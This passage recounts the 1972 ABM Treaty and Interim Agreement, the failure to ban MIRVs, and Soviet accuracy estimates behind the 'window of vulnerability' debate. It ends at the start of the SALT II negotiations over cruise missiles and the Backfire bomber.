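The two sides settled the number of sites the following April. On a flight back to Helsinki from a ski trip in Lapland, members of the two delegations informally discussed giving each side one site at its capital and one at an ICBM field. Brezhnev read this proposal to Kissinger in Moscow a few days later, and Kissinger accepted. Neither country built its second site, because Congress would not pay to defend Washington and the Soviet Union had little interest in defending a missile field. In a 1974 Protocol, Nixon and Brezhnev reduced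 the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow, and the United States kept its site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress shut down in 1975–76.

### What the treaty allowed and prohibited

In a June 1972 letter to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) explained the treaty's terms. Article I banned a nationwide defense and any "base" for one. Article III allowed up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each of two sites, within a circle of 150 kilometers' radius. The centers of the two circles had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart, which made it harder to connect the sites into a wider defense.

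The negotiators spent months on radars because a country that already had enough of them could quickly build a national defense by adding interceptors. Each side could put modern ABM radars in no more than six complexes around its capital, with each complex up to three kilometers across. It could have two large ABM radars and eighteen smaller ones at a missile field. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they would be of little use in guiding a defense of the interior. The Soviet Union later broke this rule with a radar at Krasnoyarsk.

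Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. It also banned launchers that could reload rapidly. Article VI barred both sides from giving other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop ballistic missiles. This was a practical worry because American intelligence agencies had argued for years over whether a Soviet network known as Tallinn was meant to shoot down aircraft or missiles.

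Limits on future technologies were harder to agree on. Smith wanted the treaty to cover every conceivable kind of defense, but the Joint Chiefs opposed such limits. A Soviet negotiator, Aleksander Shchukin, objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown". The treaty allowed both sides to work on new kinds of fixed, land-based defenses, such as lasers, but not to deploy them. An accompanying statement said that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, the two sides would discuss specific limits and amend the treaty. The Reagan administration reinterpreted these provisions in the 1980s to allow more work on defenses in space.

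Each side would check compliance with its own national technical means, and neither could interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things to obstruct verification. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, would take up complaints. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Smith also declared that failure to agree on fuller offensive limits within five years could be grounds for leaving. The two sides missed that deadline, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002, when it withdrew under the supreme-interests clause.

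### Whether the treaty gave up anything useful

In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's office predicted critics would complain that the United States was left with "a worthless ICBM defense and useless Washington defense" while the Soviet missile threat remained.

Much of this was true. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's staff had reported that, against the worst Soviet threat expected in 1979, Safeguard's four sites would save only about ten more ICBMs than no defense. According to the briefing notes, Congress would not fund the full system "under any circumstances". The Soviet system was poor too. Unredacted's *Missile Defenses Then and Now* cites a White House adviser who wrote in 1966 that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm it. Later research found that it could deal with only six or seven incoming ICBMs. By accepting limits, neither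 government gave up a defense that could have protected its people from the other's main force.

The administration replied that without the treaty, the Soviet Union could have built a nationwide system and made American retaliation less certain. The notes described Soviet ABM production as going at full speed, which is hard to reconcile with the CIA's report of cutbacks two years before. But the treaty also covered radars, space weapons and better interceptors that did not yet exist, and a cap on Soviet defenses gave Congress less reason to change its mind about American ones. Britain, France and China also gained, since the Moscow system had some value against their smaller forces, and the British had feared that an ABM race would make nuclear weapons unaffordable for them.

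The treaty also reduced the pressure to add offensive missiles, because military planners took even bad defenses seriously. In his 1966 forecasts, McNamara assumed that the Soviet Union would defend its major cities by the early 1970s, and he bought weapons accordingly. In 1968 the Strategic Air Command was aiming more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of the American ICBM force, at Soviet ABM sites. A larger Soviet system would have given the command a reason to ask for more missiles.

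This pressure continued after 1972. The United States kept adding warheads to its missiles, which the treaty did not restrict, and in 1991 it still had 69 warheads aimed at a single radar of the permitted Moscow system. That system was limited to 100 interceptors, which suggests that a nationwide defense would have drawn far more warheads. The evidence is not conclusive, since by then the United States had thousands of warheads and may have assigned so many to the radar simply because they were available.

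## The Interim Agreement of 1972 on offensive missiles

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles on 26 May 1972, along with the ABM Treaty. For five years, it barred both countries from starting to build new ICBM silos and set a ceiling on each country's submarine missile launchers. The Soviet Union kept about 650 more launchers than the United States, but the agreement did not limit warheads, in which the United States kept a lead.

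### American aircraft in Europe

From November 1969, the delegations under Smith and Semenov met alternately in Helsinki and Vienna for several months at a time. The Americans refused to count their aircraft in Europe and Asia, which they said were there to defend allies. According to the White House's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, the Soviets did not want to count their own medium-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe but not the United States.

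In 1970 the United States proposed freezing ICBM and submarine launchers at 1,710, the number it already had, and then cutting 100 a year for seven years. Kieninger reports that the proposal mainly targeted Soviet land-based missiles and left out American aircraft, and that the Soviets rejected it. Llewellyn Thompson of the American delegation had warned Nixon that the Soviet Union would never give up so many missiles it had just built. In December the Soviets proposed to finish an ABM treaty first and leave offensive weapons for later.

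### The private channel

On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy and offered Dobrynin a compromise. The United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union started no new ICBM silos and kept negotiating on offensive weapons. A proposal on submarines would follow. Garrity and Mahan, drawing on Nixon's secret White House recordings in *Nixon and Arms Control*, write that Dobrynin reported agreement in principle in February but that Kissinger waited until late April for a firm answer. Meanwhile the secretary of state, the secretary of defense and Smith did not know about the channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin.

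In early May Semenov outlined a similar deal to Smith, at dinner and then during five hours on a boat. Smith took it for a new Soviet proposal. Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May to complain, and Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make an offer. Kissinger told him that he could not correct Smith "because no one knows I have talked with you", according to the transcript published by the Office of the Historian.

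Smith learned of the private talks on 19 May, the day before Nixon announced the compromise. He noticed that the record of the talks contained no freeze on submarine missiles. The announcement committed the two governments only to "certain measures" on offensive weapons, and when the delegations met again in July they disagreed about whether these covered submarines, when the freeze would begin and which improvements to allow. They took almost a year to settle these questions. Smith blamed the secrecy for such mistakes, but Nixon and Kissinger thought that the normal process would have produced no agreement.

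### How submarines came in

The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and had little reason to stop. The United States was building none, but early in 1972 it was preparing a new class. In February, according to the Office of the Historian, Dobrynin complained that a freeze would halt Soviet construction and expire just as the Americans were ready to build. On 6 April he suggested leaving submarines for the next round of talks. Kissinger replied that this would leave the United States with fewer land-based missiles and at best equality in ABMs, so it would need some advantage in ABMs to compensate.

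Later that month Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow, where Brezhnev agreed to limit submarines and to retire old ICBMs as new submarines entered service. In a cable to Nixon, *Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1972), Kissinger called the result "100 percent due to the private channel". Brezhnev's paper listed 62 submarines and 950 launchers. Kissinger later told the Soviets that these figures had come from him. He had started from the 41 to 43 modern submarines the Americans thought the Soviet Union had, and added those it could build by trading in older submarines and ICBMs.

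With the ceiling settled, the two sides argued over the starting number. A higher starting number would let the Soviet Union add more launchers before it had to destroy old ones. In mid-May the Soviet delegation claimed 48 modern submarines with 16 launchers each, or 768 launchers, so the Soviet Union would have to retire 182 old launchers to reach 950. The Americans proposed 740, which would require it to retire 210. A cable in the Office of the Historian's collection calls 740 a "relatively safe arbitrary figure". American intelligence counted 209 old Soviet ICBM launchers, and the Americans chose 740, which is 950 minus 209, rounded, to make the Soviet Union give up all of them.

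### The last bargaining in Moscow

On 25 May, during the summit, Kissinger met Gromyko and a Soviet deputy premier, Leonid Smirnov. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations* shows that they worked through details the delegations had supposedly settled. Smirnov accepted the figure of 740 missiles, but Kissinger wanted it to include those on two older types of submarine, the nuclear-powered H-class and the diesel-powered G-class. Just before they broke off, Smirnov said that the Soviet figure had always included the H-class. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that neither he nor the delegation in Helsinki had realized this.

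After the ballet, Kissinger and the Soviets argued about whether to count the missiles on Soviet G-class submarines. Kissinger offered to leave them out unless the Soviets replaced them with modern ones. Smith objected from Helsinki, and Kissinger replied in a cable that the Office of the Historian quotes. There were 60 of these missiles, with ranges of 300 to 700 miles, and the submarines had to surface to fire them. They made up less than 3 percent of the Soviet force.

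The size of missile silos caused more trouble. The Americans had just accepted a Soviet text that ruled out any increase. Gromyko now offered, as a concession, to rule out only a substantial increase, and Kissinger told him he did not want it. But the delegations in Helsinki had agreed on similar wording, so Smirnov could say that he was accepting an American proposal. Kissinger asked him to define the permitted increase as 10 to 15 percent, and Smirnov wondered what they would do about an increase of 15½ percent.

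The meeting ended at 12:32 a.m. without agreement. Later that day the Soviets accepted Kissinger's terms on both points. Critics said the summit deadline had rushed the Americans. Kissinger replied that he had been willing to postpone the signing until Sunday, and the transcript supports him. It gives less support to the argument that the White House could handle such details without its experts. In his memoirs Kissinger describes his staff working out combinations of submarines on yellow pads between sessions.

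### Terms and figures

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, barred both sides from starting to build fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those already under construction. It also barred them from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for old types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. This stopped the Soviet Union from adding silos for the SS-9, its largest missile. A Protocol set the submarine ceilings, and each side could reach its ceiling only by retiring an equal number of older launchers.

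| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Total missile launchers | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

Building up to its submarine ceiling would not have changed either side's total, because each added launcher had to replace an old one. Replacement began above 656 and 740 submarine launchers, figures that some accounts mistakenly give as the submarine limits.

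The agreement contains no ICBM totals, and the Soviet government supplied none. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* repeats an American estimate of 1,618 Soviet ICBMs, while Kieninger gives 1,607. The difference may come from how analysts counted unfinished silos.

### More launchers but fewer warheads

The agreement did not limit warheads, accuracy or bombers. Both sides could replace old missiles with better ones in the same silos and submarines. They could also build mobile ICBMs, which the United States had wanted to ban because they would be hard to count. The Soviet Union had argued that a freeze should not cover a weapon neither side had. On 20 May the United States dropped the demand and instead declared, in a statement that did not bind the Soviet Union, that it would regard any deployment of mobile ICBMs as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

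The United States gained most from the freedom to add warheads because it was already deploying MIRVs. A submarine with 16 Poseidon missiles counted as 16 launchers but could carry 160 warheads, ten per missile. The White House expected MIRVs to raise the number of warheads on its Minuteman ICBMs from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new silos.

In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, cited the American lead in warheads to defend the agreement in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. According to Kieninger, Haig wrote that the 1,710 American launchers amounted to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. That is about 3.5 warheads per American launcher and 1.6 per Soviet one. The comparison held only while the Soviet Union had no MIRVs of its own, and it began deploying them in 1974.

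### Verification and the Standing Consultative Commission

Article V repeated the ABM Treaty's rules on national technical means, including the ban on concealment, but did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. The Americans stated that the ban applied to submarines being fitted out or in port, because they were worried about covered shipyards. Verification was awkward to explain in public because the United States did not officially acknowledge its reconnaissance satellites. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* show that officials were still considering after the signing whether to mention satellites in the documents for Congress.

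The Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty had created, handled questions about both the treaty and the Interim Agreement. It also worked out how to destroy old launchers. Each country had to start dismantling them when the replacement submarine began sea trials, and finish as quickly as the agreed procedures allowed. The commission met in private and could not rule on complaints, only help the two governments reach an understanding.

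This was enough to settle some disputes. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union objected to large shelters that American crews had put over Minuteman silos during construction work, and the United States made them smaller. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old ICBM launchers and completed the work within months. Satellites could photograph both the shelters and the launchers, and neither government disputed what the rule was.

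### The SS-19 and the undefined "heavy" missile

The ban on converting silos for heavy missiles was unclear because the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the day of the signing, the American delegation stated that it would consider any ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM in service, the Soviet SS-11. This was only an American interpretation, as the Soviet delegation had refused to accept a common definition.

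In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing SS-11s with the SS-19, which carried six MIRVs and had about 50 percent more volume and more than three times the throw-weight. The limit on silo dimensions did not prevent this. Making a silo 15 percent wider increases its volume by about 32 percent, and making it 15 percent deeper as well brings the increase to about 52 percent. Designers could also leave less empty space between the missile and the silo wall.

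American officials raised the SS-19 in the commission in 1975. The Soviets replied that they had never agreed to the American definition, and the United States did not charge them with a violation. But Kissinger had assured members of Congress in 1972 that the agreement prevented the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with larger ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* reported allegations that the Soviets had exploited SALT I to the limit of what was legal, if they had not broken it. The agreement's text supported the Soviet position. The negotiators had signed it knowing that the two sides had not agreed on a definition, and the later SALT II treaty treated the SS-19 as the largest permitted light missile.

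### Had the United States accepted inferiority?

The administration defended the agreement mainly by arguing that the United States had given up nothing it planned to build. It had no plans for more ICBM silos, and its next submarine could not be ready before 1978. At its current pace, the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern submarines in five years, but the agreement limited it to 62. Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress, doubted that this would persuade voters. The day before the signing, he predicted that most Americans would ask "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one".

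Wright was objecting to past American decisions, and no treaty could have produced launchers that the United States had not built. The stronger criticism was that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the agreement kept the United States from catching up in launchers. Because its missiles were larger, the Soviet Union could eventually deploy more warheads as well as more launchers. Kissinger told senators in June that the American lead would last for the five years of the agreement, but this did not address what would happen afterward.

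Comparing launchers alone also left out American advantages. The United States had about 450 B-52 bombers to the Soviet Union's roughly 190 heavy bombers, and it had aircraft in Europe and submarine bases closer to its targets. Semenov formally stated that the higher Soviet submarine ceiling only partly compensated for allied submarines and overseas bases. Smith rejected this reasoning, but on 25 May Kissinger had told Gromyko that the extra submarines and missiles were "a compensation for geographic inequality". Admitting this in public would have made the unequal numbers easier to explain, but it would have strengthened the Soviet case for counting American aircraft and bases in later talks.

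The freeze held. The Congressional Research Service (1982) counted 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers and 950 submarine launchers in December 1979. The Soviet Union had retired about 220 ICBM launchers and used its whole submarine allowance, much as planned under the Protocol. It is less certain that it would have built more without the agreement. The White House conceded in its own notes that the Soviets perhaps had no plans for more ICBMs, and the launchers they gave up were old and poorly protected. The agreement probably had a greater effect on submarines, because the Soviet Union was still building them quickly.

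Congress approved the agreement in September 1972, with an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson that asked for equal numbers in any future treaty.

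## Why multiple warheads were not banned, and what followed

The 1972 agreements limited launchers but let each side put as many warheads on a missile as the missile could carry. When the SALT talks opened in 1969, the United States had not finished testing MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not started. Several American officials wanted to ban MIRVs that year. President Nixon refused to propose a ban until April 1970, and then attached a condition that the White House expected the Soviet Union to reject. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973. By 1980 it had almost five times as many ICBM warheads as in 1970, on only slightly more missiles.

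### How a MIRV works, and when a ban could be checked

A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a small maneuvering stage, often called a bus. After the main engines burn out, the bus releases one warhead, changes its speed and direction, and releases the next toward a different target. Some earlier missiles, such as the American Polaris A3, carried a cluster of warheads that all fell around the same target, so one missile could devastate a city but could not attack several silos.

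A study on the website of FAS traces the main American decisions on MIRV development to autumn 1964. It cites Defense Department testimony to Congress as strong evidence that overwhelming Soviet missile defenses was not the main motive, although many people believed it was. MIRVs also let the United States cover more targets without buying more missiles, so a treaty limiting ABM systems would remove only one of the reasons for having MIRVs.

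Satellites could not see the warheads under a nose cone, so a ban on deployment would have required inspectors to examine missiles in their silos. In July 1969, Gerard Smith asked how much classified American design information such "screwdriver" inspections would expose, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*.

Flight tests were easier to monitor, and a new system needed many of them. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (1970), Ronald Spiers of the State Department wrote that a test ban would also have to cover clustered warheads and some kinds of decoy. He wanted both sides to announce their remaining missile tests in advance and fly them only on agreed ranges.

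But once one side had finished testing MIRVs, a test ban would not stop it from deploying them, though it would stop the other side from developing its own.

### "Stop Where We Are"

The United States first tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968. According to Kieninger, it had flown seven MIRVed Minuteman missiles by June 1969 and planned 21 more tests over the following year. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, urged Nixon to propose an immediate test moratorium to the Soviet Union. Kissinger advised against it, telling Nixon it would "tie your hand on strategic arms questions".

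Smith, who headed both the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the SALT delegation, had a broader plan called "Stop Where We Are". Both countries would freeze their missiles, bombers and defenses and stop testing new types, including MIRVs. The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for 19 June 1969 record Smith's estimate that 79 percent of American ICBMs would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under the plan, and 44 percent without any agreement. Kissinger said the paper suggested that such a freeze would favor the United States and so might be hard to negotiate.

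A CIA official at the meeting thought the plan would be the easiest of the American options to verify, because any new construction or testing would be suspicious. But Laurence Lynn of Kissinger's staff pointed out that if the treaty banned everything, any unexplained Soviet activity could alarm Washington, and the United States could not respond without breaking the treaty.

The Joint Chiefs opposed a halt to MIRV testing. Wheeler (1969), in *Proposal for a Moratorium on Certain Strategic Weapons Systems*, argued that the Soviets might test MIRVs in ways the United States would not recognize, and that the United States needed MIRVs to cover a growing list of Soviet targets, including some 300 ICBM launchers then under construction. If the Soviet Union stopped building missiles, he thought the United States should agree to build no more either, rather than give up MIRV tests. He recalled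 that the Soviet Union had ended a nuclear test moratorium without warning in 1961.

Smith thought arms control made no sense if it could not restrict technology. In July he warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon did not let him present the plan to the Soviets. On 21 July the president told him to explore Soviet intentions without revealing the full range of American options. When the talks began in Helsinki that November, Smith had no authority to raise MIRVs. The Soviet delegation did not raise them either, perhaps because it expected Congress to pressure the Americans into doing so.

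### Two offers that could not meet

In March 1970 Nixon asked for four negotiating options, one of which banned MIRVs (State Department, *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, 1970). In April the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Senator Brooke's resolution, which called for a halt to new offensive and defensive deployments. That month the American delegation offered a MIRV ban, and the Soviets made a counteroffer.

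| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American offer would have preserved the American lead. By then, as Spiers had reported in March, the United States had tested MIRVs enough to deploy them with confidence, at least for getting through Soviet defenses. It could have manufactured warheads and their buses, stored them, and installed them if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet Union could not have tested a MIRV, so it would have had no reliable design to manufacture.

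The Soviet offer would have let the Soviet Union catch up by testing MIRVs until they worked, while the United States had to stop making and deploying them. Without inspectors, neither side could have verified the bans on production and deployment.

Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed their proposal to satisfy Congress and to be unacceptable to Moscow. The analyst Michael Krepon writes in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that the Americans also demanded inspections of anti-aircraft missile sites and the dismantling of early-warning radars. He quotes Kissinger writing in his memoirs that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations".

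A member of the American delegation later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the negotiators had asked to add a ban on production while keeping the demand for inspections. Washington refused. An advisory committee chaired by John McCloy, a former high commissioner in Germany, also wanted a better offer. In a paper published by the National Security Archive, the committee judged that no American proposal had yet met either side's minimum need for assurance against cheating. McCloy told Nixon in June 1970 that a MIRV ban might be impossible to negotiate later if the two sides dropped it from the main package. The United States finished its MIRV tests that summer.

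### The Soviet Union catches up

By the spring of 1973 Kissinger wanted to stop the Soviet MIRV program. His paper *SALT MIRV Limitations* gave Nixon three options, and Nixon chose a freeze on MIRVed ICBMs. The United States would stop at 350 MIRVed Minuteman missiles instead of the planned 550, and the Soviet Union would have no MIRVed ICBMs at all. In return, the Soviet Union could keep its lead in the total number of missiles. Brezhnev rejected the proposal in May. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

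The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs that summer and deploying them in 1974. That November, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side, which left room for thousands of additional warheads. SALT II later limited the number of warheads on each type of missile. START II would have banned MIRVed ICBMs, but it never took effect.

*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) publishes records that show how the Soviet ICBM force grew. They come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Soviet party leadership on defense industry. The totals below are sums of the figures in those records and count every warhead in a cluster, although a cluster could attack only one target.

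| Year | Soviet ICBMs | Soviet ICBM warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,254 | about 1,250 |
| 1980 | 1,398 | about 6,000 |
| 1990 | 1,398 | about 6,500 |

The American ICBM force grew from 1,054 warheads before MIRVs to about 2,200 by the mid-1970s. The United States still had more strategic warheads overall than the Soviet Union, because it put far more of them on submarines. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), MIRVs pushed the superpowers' arsenals past 10,000 warheads.

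Even supporters of a ban underestimated the growth in Soviet numbers. Spiers forecast up to 4,600 Soviet warheads by the end of the 1970s, of which 3,300 would be able to attack hardened targets such as silos. The Soviets had more warheads than he expected, but they were much less accurate.

### The arithmetic of attacking silos

Planners usually assigned two warheads to each silo in case one missed or failed. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses two missiles to destroy at most one. A missile with ten warheads can threaten five silos, so 200 such missiles could attack the 1,000 Minuteman silos. The Soviet Union had 308 silos for its largest ICBMs.

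The success of this attack depends on accuracy. Let R be the distance within which a warhead destroys a silo. If shots scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is:

1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, the chance is one half, by the definition of CEP. A more powerful warhead has a larger R, but R grows only with the cube root of explosive yield. Halving the CEP therefore helps as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful.

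The table uses an illustrative R of 300 meters and assumes that two warheads succeed or fail independently.

| CEP | One warhead destroys the silo | At least one of two does | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m | 12% | 22% | 775 |
| 400 m | 32% | 54% | 458 |
| 250 m | 63% | 86% | 136 |
| 220 m | 72% | 92% | 76 |

At a CEP of 250 meters, a ten-warhead missile destroys 4.3 silos on average. If each silo contains a Minuteman III with three warheads, the attacker uses ten warheads to destroy about thirteen. At 400 meters, the missile destroys 2.7 silos and about eight warheads, so the attacker uses more warheads than it destroys.

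Real attacks would probably be less successful than this. Some missiles would fail to launch, and the first warhead's explosion could destroy or deflect the second, an effect called fratricide. Leitenberg (2026) points out that such technical and tactical obstacles limited Soviet forces as much as American ones.

### Team B and the "window of vulnerability"

In the late 1970s many American analysts expected that the Soviet Union would be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own. The United States would still have submarines and bombers, but critics of SALT II worried that these could not destroy Soviet silos. A president could then retaliate only against Soviet cities, knowing that the remaining Soviet missiles could destroy American cities. The critics called the period from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived the "window of vulnerability",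 and feared that the Soviet Union would use it to expand its influence even if it never attacked.

These fears rested partly on estimates of how accurate Soviet missiles were. In 1974 American intelligence put the CEP of the first Soviet MIRVed missiles at no better than about 470 meters. In 1976 the government asked a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to reassess the intelligence. The panel challenged this estimate and argued that the Soviet Union was trying to gain the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. The official figure later fell to about 400 meters. After the Soviet Union began testing improved missiles in October 1977, American analysts estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 meters.

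Podvig compared these figures with the Soviet records. The first MIRVed missiles had a CEP of 650 to 700 meters, so even the estimate that Team B thought too cautious had greatly overstated their accuracy. The improved missiles had a CEP of 350 to 400 meters. Missiles with a CEP of 220 meters did not enter service until the late 1980s, and the Soviet government decided to develop them only in 1983.

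Podvig then estimated how many Minuteman silos the Soviet force could have destroyed. His model assumed that 85 percent of Soviet missiles would work and that there would be no fratricide. When he used the American figures for accuracy and yield, the model gave the same results as American intelligence. With the Soviet figures, the Soviet force was barely able to destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos in 1991, while American intelligence thought it could already do so in 1981.

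The records have some gaps. Most of the accuracy data come from one official's papers, and the Soviets tested the missiles over about 6,300 kilometers, but American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers away. The missiles would probably have been less accurate over the longer distance, which would strengthen his conclusion.

American intelligence also overestimated how many Soviet missiles would survive an American first strike. It expected about 650 of 1,400 to survive, but Podvig estimates that about 300 would have survived in 1979. Some American estimates held that Soviet silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the strongest were built to withstand 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150.

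Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union wanted MIRVs mainly to have more warheads available for retaliation. It spent heavily on protecting silos and on mobile missiles, and in 1980 it shelved a guided warhead that would have been far more accurate. These decisions are good evidence that it was not planning a first strike, though they could not have reassured American officials who did not know about them. American fear of vulnerability helped justify two accurate new missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident II. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, but still recommended putting the MX in existing silos.

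### Could a ban have been negotiated in 1969?

Kieninger calls the failure to pursue a ban a self-defeating mistake. Nixon and Kissinger counted on American technology to restore some of the superiority their country had lost, and they misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would follow. Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully when he and Nixon made the decision. In 1979 he told senators that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs.

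Krepon doubts that Kissinger overlooked the danger of MIRVs. In July 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum explaining that American ICBMs would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. On this reading, he and Nixon understood the danger and accepted it. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, later defended the choice, arguing that Congress was hostile to military spending and that MIRVs were a relatively cheap way to respond to the Soviet buildup.

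Kissinger gave his reasons in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in Time. He wrote that MIRVs were the only strategic offensive program with funding, and that the administration doubted Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones in the foreseeable future. He also said that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. Podvig's findings suggest that the doubt about Soviet accuracy was more reasonable than it seemed in 1983. The claim about hints is weaker, because Nixon had forbidden his delegation to explore a ban.

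Moscow would probably have refused a ban anyway. A ban on MIRV tests in 1969 would have left the United States with a partly tested MIRV and the Soviet Union with none. The Soviet Union had rejected the 1964 freeze when it was behind, and its 1970 offer protected its freedom to test. It also began developing its first MIRVed missile in 1969, according to Podvig's records. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced both a MIRV ban and tight ABM limits on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

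The evidence that Moscow might have accepted is thinner. The delegate who spoke to WGBH said senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though it would have left the United States ahead. In July 1969 Smith heard that a test ban could be agreed quickly, but he dismissed such reports from junior officials as probably "irresponsible chit-chat". Kieninger acknowledges that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted "Stop Where We Are".

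The Soviet reply in 1970 does not settle whether a ban was possible, because the American offer would have let only the United States produce a working MIRV. A ban offered in the spring of 1969, after only a few American tests, would have left the Soviet Union at a smaller disadvantage. The Soviets might still have refused, but the United States could then have resumed testing, so it would have lost little by trying.

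## SALT II, an unratified treaty that both sides mostly observed

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, after almost seven years of negotiation under three American presidents. It set equal ceilings on each side's missiles and bombers and capped the number of warheads on each type of missile. The US Senate never voted on it, but both governments kept within most of its limits until November 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one of them.

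### Equal numbers at Vladivostok

The talks opened in Geneva in November 1972, two months after Congress had asked for equal numbers in any future treaty. American officials could not agree on what should be equal. James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense in July 1973, wanted equal throw-weight, according to *SALT II*, the official history of the talks by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. He feared for the Minuteman force, which he wanted to keep for limited nuclear strikes because its crews could switch targets quickly. Kissinger asked why it mattered if ICBMs were vulnerable as long as the other weapons survived.

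In 1974 the United States proposed equal throw-weight for MIRVed ICBMs. American officials preferred versions that set the limit at 1.3 million pounds, exactly what the planned force of 550 Minuteman III missiles could carry. Soviet leaders rejected the idea at that summer's summit.

In October Brezhnev offered a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, to compensate for British and French submarine missiles. Kissinger told President Gerald Ford that the planned American force was 1,976, and that the extra 200 would give the Soviet Union no meaningful advantage. He still advised Ford to insist on equality because of the likely reaction at home. At Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November, Brezhnev accepted 2,400 for each side, of which 1,320 could be MIRVed missiles. He also stopped asking to count American aircraft in Europe. The agreement allowed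 the United States about 400 more launchers and bombers than it planned to have, but Ford told his advisers that the ceilings were lower than American estimates of what the Soviet Union would build without an agreement.

### Cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber

Ford and Brezhnev expected to finish the treaty in 1975, but they disagreed about two new weapons. One was the cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar. The United States was well ahead in developing it. Under the Vladivostok terms, every air-to-surface missile with a range above 600 kilometers counted toward the 2,400 limit if a heavy bomber carried it. Soviet officials thought this covered cruise missiles, while the Americans said it meant only ballistic ones. Dobrynin complained to Kissinger in August 1975 that the American reading would give the United States "11,000 free warheads".

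The other was a Soviet bomber that the Americans called the Backfire. It could reach the United States on a one-way flight, so American negotiators wanted to count it as a heavy bomber. The Soviets replied that it was a medium-range aircraft. The American FB-111, which nobody proposed to count, had similar performance. Pentagon analysts thought the Backfire best suited to targets near the Soviet Union, and Schlesinger regarded it as a political problem. Brezhnev had personally given his word about its purpose. According to Kissinger, he "exploded" over the subject when he met Ford in Helsinki in July 1975.

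In January 1976 Kissinger took a proposal to Moscow that would count the Backfire, a bomber the Soviet Union was already producing, and in exchange count American surface ships armed with cruise missiles. While he was there, Admiral James Holloway told Ford that the Navy had no program to put such missiles on surface ships. Ford said he was "dumbfounded". In February Ford offered to defer both weapons to later talks, but he left office without a treaty.

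### Carter's proposal for deep cuts

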